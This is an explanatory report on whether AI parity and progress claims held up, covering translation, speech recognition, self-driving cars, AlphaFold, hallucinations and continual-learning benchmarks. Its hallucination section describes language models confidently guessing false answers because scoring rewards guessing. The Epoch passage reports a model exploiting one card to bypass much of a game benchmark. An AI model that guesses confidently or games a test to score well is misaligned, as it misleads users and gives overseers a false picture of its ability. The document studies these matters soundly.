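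The two groups of critics then worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). A bilingual co-author checked translations of 150 sentences without knowing who or what had produced them, and found errors in 118 of the machine's, 81 of one professional translator's and 103 of another's. The machine was clearly worse than the first professional but, on this count, not significantly worse than the second, so whether a machine has reached parity depends partly on which human it is compared with.

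In 2018 an English-to-Czech system also outscored human translators under the old rules. The following year the contest used only texts originally written in English and let raters see the whole document, and they scored the human translations significantly higher than the same system's.

### Translation under the stricter rules

That contest, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), has since adopted most of what the critics asked for. In 2025 its organisers used documents in their original language, picked difficult ones where they had enough to choose from, and had professional annotators judge the results. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations reached the top group for only 6 of the 15 language pairs. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google.

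This is much stronger evidence than Microsoft had in 2018, but it isn't a comparison with the best that people can do. On SlatorPod's *AI translation state of the art with Tom Kocmi and Alon Lavie*, Kocmi noted that the human translators had faced fatigue and time pressure and had to work without the machine drafts that many professionals now start from.

By 2026 machine translation was being judged partly against machine output. WMT (2026) tells participants that any reference translations they receive are machine translations that people have edited, or that organisers have selected and reviewed automatically. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that an AI judge ranked human-edited machine output first and translations that people had written from scratch in the middle. The paper acknowledges that this may only mean that AI judges favour translations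 that stay close to the structure of the original.

Automatic scores are a poor basis for parity claims. At WMT25, one system came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the leaders. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that when names in the reference translations were wrong, two common measures reversed the order of 8 out of 36 pairs of systems.

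Machines are further behind human translators on small languages and specialist terms. For medical texts in Tetun, a language of East Timor, *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) reports average ratings of 4.43 out of 5 for human translations and 4.02 for a language model's. WMT (2025) described general translation between major languages as nearly human in quality, but called the consistent use of legal, financial and scientific terms "far from being solved". FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) found that models translating scientific texts from English to Turkish were still much worse than experts at following expert terminology. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the AI company Cohere, calls an older test of general translation mostly "solved" but warns that the 2026 test is significantly harder.

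### Speech recognition, and which humans to compare it with

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing ones, $I$ the number of extra ones, and $N$ the number of words the person said. Suppose someone says "we can meet at the station at ten" and the machine writes "we can't meet at station at ten". That is two errors in eight words, an error rate of 25%. The two errors count equally, even though "can't" reverses the meaning and the missing "the" barely affects it.

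In October 2016 another Microsoft team claimed human parity in transcribing telephone conversations (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). They used recordings from two collections. In Switchboard, strangers discuss a set topic, while in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. IBM then hired its own transcribers and published their error rates in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017):

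| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM concluded that parity was possible on Switchboard "although not achieved yet", and "a distant dream" for CallHome. It measured human performance by the best of three transcribers, a demanding standard, but even the weakest did better than Microsoft's system on both collections. In August 2017 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, level with IBM's best transcriber. Microsoft's claim of parity had therefore been about ten months early for Switchboard's conversations between strangers and much too early for CallHome's conversations between friends.

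Both collections also cover a narrow range of speakers. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's product had the lowest rates, 27% and 15%. Both are well above the 5.8% reported in 2016, although that figure came from a research system, not the commercial product. The gap remained when the researchers compared short phrases with identical wording, so differences in grammar or vocabulary can't have been the main cause.

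Developers have since trained systems on far more varied recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio, compared with about 2,000 hours for a typical Switchboard system. But transcription can cause trouble in difficult conditions. Speech was the hardest kind of material at WMT25, which Kocmi and colleagues attribute to probable transcription errors. They had used a 2023 version of Whisper to transcribe YouTube clips, and it sometimes produced words nobody had said. They had also chosen the clips for their difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary dictation, where machines probably match most people.

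### Driving 98% of the way

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that a computer steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They operated the accelerator and the brakes.

The share of miles, 98.2%, is a misleading measure of how close the system was to finished. The men steered for about 51 miles. If they took over for half a mile at a time, they did so about 100 times, or once every 28 miles. American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 500,000 miles. Going from 28 miles to 500,000 is an increase of about 18,000 times, or 14 doublings. Not every takeover prevents a crash, but if even one in a hundred did, seven or eight doublings would remain. As a share of miles, the full 14 doublings would be a rise from 98.2% to 99.9999%.

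Each doubling of the distance between failures also takes more driving than the one before. Engineers can see ten failures in a day when a car fails every 28 miles, but they need five million miles of driving to see ten when it fails every 500,000. The remaining failures tend to have many different causes, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If 100 causes are equally common, fixing one of them increases the distance between failures by only 1%.

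A spotless record can also prove less than it seems to. If a car fails at a rate of $r$ per mile, independently from mile to mile, its chance of driving $m$ miles without a failure is $e^{-rm}$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below $r$, one needs a failure-free run of about

$$m = \frac{3}{r}$$

Google announced in August 2012 that its test cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. That record rules out only accident rates above one per 100,000 miles, which is five times the human rate of recorded crashes. Google's staff were also ready to take over throughout. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that showing a lower death rate than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

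### Google's five years and Musk's two

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In April 2017 Google's project, by then called Waymo, began giving rides to selected members of the public in Phoenix, with an employee behind the wheel. Those rides fulfilled the forecast only on the loosest reading. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast.

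Waymo's reports to California for those years show steady progress. Its test drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles in 2015 and once every 30,000 miles in 2020, so the distance doubled roughly every 13 months. The trend is approximate, because companies choose their own test roads and have some freedom in which takeovers they count. But it suggests that Brin was right that the cars were improving and wrong about how many doublings were left.

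Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said in June 2016 that he considered autonomous driving basically solved and complete autonomy less than two years away. Two years later, every Tesla still needed a driver ready to take over. In January 2025, Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to replace the computers in many cars whose owners had paid for full self-driving. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat, and started removing the employees from some cars in January 2026.

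Waymo was far ahead by then. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel by September 2025, and in early 2026 it was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Waymo's own researchers calculate that its cars have about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same places. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, supports this comparison and found 92% fewer injury claims. The mileage was still too small to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths, since human drivers would cause only one or two in 127 million miles.

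By January 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin to the federal regulator. The news site Electrek estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by then. That is about one crash per 57,000 miles, nearly all with an employee on board. Many of the crashes were minor, and human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so the figure doesn't show whether the cars were better or worse than people.

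Many Waymo cars also stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked streets during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once, which human drivers rarely do. An average failure rate doesn't show this risk, because the formula above assumes that failures are independent.

### AlphaFold 2 and the blind contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. For about 50 years, researchers had tried to predict it from the amino acid sequence alone.

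Since 1994 they have tested their methods in a contest called CASP, held every two years. The organisers collect sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found, or are about to find, but have not published. Teams send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. The main score, GDT, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom. If those percentages are 80, 92, 98 and 100, the score is 92.5.

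In November 2020 the organisers announced the results of the fourteenth contest. AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest group of proteins. Two years earlier, the best score for that group had been about 60. The organisers regarded scores of around 90 as comparable with experimental results. AlphaFold 2's typical error in backbone position was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said the problem was in some sense solved.

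The claim that protein structure prediction had been solved has largely held up. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists around the world use them. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

But the claim covered only the shape of a single protein chain. AlphaFold 2 did not explain how a chain folds, and it usually gives one shape even for proteins that switch between several. It was not designed to show how a drug binds to a protein or what a single mutation does, and it assigns low confidence to the many regions that have no fixed shape. DeepMind needed further models to predict how proteins fit together and bind to other molecules. In 2023, Tom Terwilliger and colleagues compared the predictions with experimental data and found that even the most confident parts had about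 twice the error of good experimental structures, and that about a tenth of those parts were substantially wrong. They recommended treating a prediction as a hypothesis.

The contest made the original claim easy to trust. DeepMind could not have trained on the answers, because nobody had published them. It did not choose the proteins, the measure or the judges, and about 100 other groups attempted the same task. Microsoft chose its own raters and human translators in 2018, and its own transcribers in 2016. Each choice was reasonable, but its systems no longer matched humans when other researchers chose differently. Protein predictions can also be checked against an experimental answer that doesn't depend on anybody's taste, which no contest can provide for translation.

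### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation in important areas within five years (Dostert, 1954) | Overtaken | It took decades and entirely different methods |
| Parity with professionals on Chinese news (Microsoft, 2018) | Held narrowly | True of single sentences, not of whole articles |
| Machines translate as well as professionals (2026) | Held narrowly | Often true of general text in major languages, less so of small languages and specialist terms |
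| Parity in transcribing telephone conversations (Microsoft, 2016) | Overtaken | Better transcribers beat the system, and a later one drew level on Switchboard |
| Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years (Brin, 2012) | Overtaken | Driverless rides for the public began in 2020 |
| Driving is basically solved, with complete autonomy in two years (Musk, 2016) | Failed | Tesla missed the date by years, and Waymo's service covers only certain areas |
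| Protein structure prediction is in some sense solved (Moult, 2020) | Held | True of most single proteins |

Musk's claim is the hardest of these to judge. If "solved" means that a car can drive itself through a large city more safely than a human driver, it is reasonable to say the claim has since come true, because Waymo has achieved this or come close. But Musk promised complete autonomy, and a car that can drive only in areas its maker has prepared for it isn't completely autonomous.

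## Have models stopped making things up, and can they learn on the job?

Progress on hallucinations in language models has also been slower than the heads of two AI companies forecast. A hallucination is a model's confident statement of something false or made up. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. That month, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Altman told an audience in Delhi the same month that the problem would be in a "much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer talk about it by then.

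### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explained why the problem persists. The problem starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can learn spelling from millions of examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from another's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they argue, one should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first round of training.

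Such a model could still learn to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over 1,000 such questions it gains about three points and makes about 997 false statements. A model that admits it doesn't know gets zero, so developers who choose models by their scores will choose the one that guesses.

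OpenAI's blog post about the paper gave a real example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, wins on accuracy even though it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and charging it $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. If its chance of being right is $p$, an answer is worth on average

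$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point, and on the SimpleQA figures o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

A separate hallucination test would not remove the incentive to guess as long as the main tests keep rewarding guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". But their argument doesn't cover every kind of hallucination. A model that misreports a document it has just read already has the information it needs, and it probably has no internal sign that its answer is a guess.

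### Four leading models in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

It measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, out of all the questions it didn't get right. The first rate below comes from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the other three come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

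| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is the share of wrong guesses among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 20, it gives about 12 false answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 25% of the other 60 gives 15. The second model has a much lower hallucination rate but gives more false answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and be useless.

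Still, a lack of ability can't explain the wide range in guessing, from 4% to 59%, because all four models were among the strongest available. This supports the argument that guessing depends heavily on what developers reward. It also means a developer can largely remove this type of hallucination, at least on short factual questions.

Progress was uneven in the period the two forecasts covered. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model gave false answers to 33% of questions on PersonQA, a test about public figures, up from 16% for the older o1. In August it reported that GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, made about 80% fewer factual errors than o3. Access to a search engine also helps, because the model can look up facts such as birthdays instead of guessing them.

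Suleyman's forecast failed. Hallucinations were common at the end of 2025, and in autumn 2026 two of the most capable models still guessed on at least half of the questions they couldn't answer. Altman's forecast is harder to judge. "Much, much better" is vague, but it fairly describes a 2025 model with a search engine. People were still talking about the problem, though. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court cases involving material that AI had invented.

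### Why new learning wipes out old

A person who gets a fact wrong at work usually remembers the correction. A language model can use a correction for the rest of the conversation, but its weights don't change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze the weights when they release a model, and that the "memories" a chatbot keeps about a user are stored text it can look up. Continual learning means learning from experience after deployment without losing what the model already knew. Some people regard it as the last big obstacle to AGI.

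Developers could keep training the model, but networks that learn new material tend to lose the old, often suddenly, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network to add one to other numbers, and it forgot how to do this as it learned to add two.

A network with two weights shows why. Let its output be $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at zero. The first task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and gradient descent settles on $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1$. The second task is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only $w_1$ affects this answer, so training raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The network now answers 4 on the first task instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, but gradient descent didn't reach them because training on the second task doesn't measure the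 error on the first.

Developers usually avoid the problem by mixing old training examples with the new ones. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small addition, a method called low-rank adaptation. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million numbers. The addition is the product of two narrow grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The method works well for small adjustments. Transformer compares the additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, and says that turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of them.

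### "Overcoming catastrophic forgetting"

In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, tries to protect the weights that mattered most for the old task. While the network learns task B, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

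Here $L_B$ is the error on the new task, $\theta_i$ is a weight, and $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is its value after task A. $F_i$ measures how strongly the network's answers on task A depend on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its value after task A, and it pulls harder on the weights that matter more for that task.

They tested it on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task, and on ten Atari games that a single network learned in turn. The network never got good at more than one game at a time with ordinary training, but adding the penalty let it learn several and stay good at them. It still scored lower than ten separate networks would have.

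The two-weight network shows a limitation of the penalty. Both weights matter equally for the first task, so both springs are equally stiff. With $\lambda = 1$, the minimum is at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The network now gets both tasks wrong, answering 3 instead of 2 on the first and 2 instead of 3 on the second. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the way lowering $w_2$ would make up for raising $w_1$. With a penalty that covered every pair of weights, the minimum here would solve both tasks perfectly, but for a network with a million weights that penalty would need a trillion numbers.

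Elastic weight consolidation did much worse when other researchers changed the test. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias (2019) trained networks to recognize the ten digits one pair at a time, starting with 0 and 1. When they gave the network the pair each image came from, the method scored about 99%. When the network had to choose among all ten digits, the method scored 20%, the same as ordinary training. A network that could recognize only the last pair would also score 20%. Methods that kept training the network on old examples, or imitations of them, scored over 90%.

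In 2020, Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania published an even less flattering comparison. Their method, GDumb, does not learn continually. As examples arrive, it stores a limited number of them, keeping the classes balanced, and discards the rest. Before answering, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples alone. GDumb beat recently published continual-learning methods in almost all the experiments, often by a wide margin. It isn't a solution, because nobody would retrain a large language model for every question. But its results suggest that much of the reported progress was on tests where a method could do well without learning continually.

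A model that learns on the job must also stay able to learn new things, as well as preserve old knowledge. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of photograph apart. They tested it only on the current task, so forgetting earlier ones couldn't hurt its score. Its accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a network with a single layer. One cause was that many of its units had stopped responding. If a rectified linear unit's input is always negative, no gradient reaches its weights, so it can't recover. Resetting a few of the least useful units at regular intervals kept the network able to learn, but a reset unit loses whatever it had learned, so this remedy conflicts with preserving old knowledge.

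### Is learning on the job hard?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rated them 5 out of 10 at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking hard about what appealed to the audience. He called the models' inability to improve in this way a "huge huge problem" and couldn't see how anyone would fix it within the next few years.

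Patel compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next one. No instructions would be good enough to produce a saxophonist. He had seen something similar in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which replaces its record of a long session with a summary. Afterwards it would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He put even odds on AI being able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

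The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the difference between models and people is one of degree. People mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but they are improving at both. He also thought that something other than learning was holding models back on most useful tasks. In programming, for instance, they usually failed because they got confused, not because they hadn't learned enough about the project.

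Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic than Patel. According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". By January some people online were speculating that Anthropic had already made the breakthrough, but no published result supported the rumour.

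Google's Nested Learning paper, published in November 2025, describes a network in which some weights change quickly in response to new information while others change slowly and preserve what was learned earlier. This is somewhat like the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex learns gradually. HOPE, a model built this way, did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks. It had at most 1.3 billion weights, around a thousandth of the estimated size of Google's leading model at the time.

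Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Google's work was not a breakthrough and that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". In his view, a system that learns as people do would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is facing, and learn the answer without overwriting older knowledge. Google tested only the last of these abilities, using data that researchers had prepared. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that his results were enough.

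### Thirty games without improvement

Amodei and Patel were both arguing from impressions. In July 2026, Epoch AI published a test that could show whether models improve with practice. Epoch had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes up to 21 objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it needs little spatial reasoning, so weakness in that area can't explain a poor score. An experienced player takes two to four hours to finish the part Epoch used.

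In the first version, a model played the game 10 or 30 times in a row. It could take notes, and it was told that only the last fifth of the games would count, so it could experiment in the others. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that scores stayed roughly flat over 30 games, far below the 20 objectives an experienced player had reached. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones, but they did so from the first game.

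The models' main weakness was an elementary one. In this game, damage takes the form of "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. If a player uses one card per round and loses $f$ more to fatigue, a deck of 24 cards lasts

$$\frac{24}{1+f}$$

rounds. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets 15 rounds. Random play loses 3.5 and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, and practice didn't teach them to do better. They also experimented very little. Players can choose among 32 basic types of deck, and the best type may be worth twice as many objectives as the worst, but each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice games.

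Epoch then gave the models an experienced player's advice, which added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. So in July the models had trouble both writing useful notes and following them.

### The card that Epoch banned

Epoch changed the test considerably over the following months. To separate learning from skill, it began to compare full runs with short ones:

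$$\text{learning gain} = \text{score after eight practice games} - \text{score without practice}$$

In both cases the score is the better of two games, so a model that plays very well from the start has a high score even though its learning gain is zero.

For *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Epoch AI also recruited 15 people, two of whom dropped out early. The participants played through a text interface with the same information as the models and earned $30 an hour plus a bonus for good results. The best of them completed all 21 objectives.

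GPT-6 Astra, released in September, then got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*. It had found that a single card let it bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue. Epoch banned the card. With the card allowed, the test would mostly have measured whether a model spots one trick, and several other leading models scored about the same with or without it. Finding a winning trick is arguably what a good learner does, and the best human player had used the same card, but GPT-6 Astra's perfect games are weak evidence of learning unless it needed practice to find the card.

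Generality Labs, a firm that Epoch hired to audit the test, called it "extremely well constructed" as a game but was more critical of it as a test of continual learning. Models could carry lessons forward only in their notes and in the automatic summaries that replace older text when it grows too long. The auditors found notes full of irrelevant anecdotes and uncorrected contradictions, and recommended making models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it regards keeping notes in order as part of the ability being tested, but it agreed that models could probably learn more than the test shows.

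At the time of the audit, learning gains were zero or negative. By October, Epoch AI had reported that Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one version of the test and that other leading models gained two or three. These figures are imprecise because Epoch now does only five runs per setting. If scores typically vary by two objectives from run to run, the 95% margin of error on a learning gain is about 2.5 objectives, so a gain of two could be luck, while a gain of five would be clearly real.

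Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, so this change came within five months of Epoch's finding that models didn't improve at all.

Epoch didn't measure people and models in quite the same way. It couldn't make anyone play a first game twice, so it measured people's improvement from their first two games to their last two. Those first games didn't count, and players may have tried less hard in them, which would make people seem to learn more than they did. Epoch saw no sign of this in the records of the games. If players did try less hard, the models are even closer to people than the title suggests. But with only 13 people, all from the designers' personal and professional networks, the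 study can't measure very precisely how well people learn, and a board game with a fixed list of objectives is easier to learn from than most jobs.

### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's Seed research group, covers a much wider range of work. It has 134 tasks in science, programming, professional work, mathematics and games, and models had at least 12 hours for each. A model could submit its work repeatedly, and a hidden judge returned a score or comments.

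Scores rose over the 12 hours, but that alone doesn't show learning. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each fresh attempt, it has a 74% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts, even if it remembers nothing between them. ByteDance therefore compared two ways of giving Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks. The model averaged 43.0 points out of 100 in one continuous run, while its best result from six separate two-hour attempts, with everything deleted in between, averaged 36.1.

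Luck alone can't explain the 6.9-point difference. But the difference doesn't prove that the model learned lessons, because in the continuous run it also kept its unfinished work, which could have raised its score without any learning. ByteDance didn't separate the two effects.

One case does look more like learning. GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours and 224 submissions reconstructing the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, though only 27 submissions improved it noticeably. The comments showed that its estimate of how the two black holes moved was the weakest part, so it concentrated on that. Later it kept the solution fixed while it repaired smaller errors.

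ByteDance also calculated that learning speed doubles about every three months. It measured how many points each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks where all models started with similarly low scores. The gain rose about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. That increase probably reflects both better learning and greater programming skill, since a stronger programmer also gets further in two hours without feedback.

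The average score follows an S-shaped curve very closely:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and $\beta$ the steepness. ByteDance presents this as a law of learning, but other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. The score counts only the best result so far, so it can never fall, and *EdgeBench* can't detect forgetting. It also doesn't test whether a model that has finished one task does better on the next.

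### Do notes count as learning?

The models in both tests improved without any change to their weights. Transformer defines learning as a model updating its weights. By that definition the models learned nothing, and they are like the man in *Memento* who can't form new memories and relies on notes. But Patel's test for learning on the job doesn't depend on where a model's understanding is stored. His test was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would.

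In a simple case, the two kinds of learning even give identical answers. Suppose a model with all its weights at zero sees examples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$. Its weights become $w = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, and its answer to a new question $x$ is

$$w \cdot x = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

The right-hand side needs no weights. It is the sum of the examples' answers, each multiplied by how similar its question is to the new one. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a simplified form of attention does exactly this with text the model has just read. Real language models are far more complicated, so this doesn't prove that they learn from notes in the same way, but it does show that frozen weights don't rule out learning.

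Notes have practical limits, however. An office worker who reads and hears 20,000 words a day takes in about 27,000 tokens, or 3.4 million in six months. Epoch lets most models hold 250,000 tokens before a summary replaces older text, so a model in that job would have to condense six months of experience about fourteenfold. Much of it can be dropped without loss, but Patel worried about the part that people can't easily put into words, such as an editor's feeling for when a joke has gone on too long. A board game hardly tests this, because a lesson like "avoid fatigue early" is easy to write down.

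Developers may also prefer notes because people can read, correct and delete them. A model whose weights changed with every conversation could learn bad behavior from malicious users, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before its release might no longer apply.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations largely eliminated by 2025 (Suleyman, 2023) | Failed | They were still common at the end of 2025, and two leading models guessed heavily in autumn 2026 |
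| Much better in two years, and no longer a topic (Altman, 2023) | Failed | The first half is arguably true, the second plainly false |
| Catastrophic forgetting overcome (Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2017) | Held narrowly | True of the original tests, not when a network had to choose among everything it had learned |
| Continual learning is easier than it looks (Amodei, 2025) | Open | Models soon began to learn from notes, but nobody has shown the same for weights |
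| Continual learning solved in a satisfying way in 2026 (Douglas) | Open | The year isn't over, and "satisfying" has no agreed meaning |

If learning on the job requires a model's weights to change, Douglas's forecast will almost certainly fail, since fewer than four weeks are left and neither Epoch's nor ByteDance's results involve a model whose weights change as it works. If notes count as learning, he was right about the direction and perhaps a little early. Models now improve with practice at a game they didn't know, but nobody has yet shown one that gets better at a job over six months.

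## How often do published fixes survive an independent test?

Famous claims, such as Suleyman's about hallucinations, are not a fair sample of what AI researchers announce. Most papers report something much smaller, for example a change to a network that improves a test score by a few per cent. Several research groups have collected many of these changes, tested them under equal conditions and counted how many still helped. GDumb did this for continual learning.

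### Changes to the transformer

Researchers proposed many changes to the transformer in the three years after its invention in 2017, but the most widely used models adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 of these changes in a single codebase at Google. They trained every version on the same text, mostly with the same settings, and where they could, they kept either its size or the computation it required close to the original transformer's.

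Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Of 51 variants, 15 finished training with a lower error than the standard transformer's 1.838, but some only barely. One reached 1.834, a gain of 0.004, while repeated short runs of the standard model varied by about 0.005. The changes that clearly helped were mostly small ones, such as a new activation function, or ones that made the network bigger or slower. Others were developed in the same codebase as the test, so a fix may depend on software details that its inventors did not report.

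Using the same settings for everything could have put some changes at a disadvantage. To check, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Its error after a short run fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the new code, and the six who replied all said it was correct.

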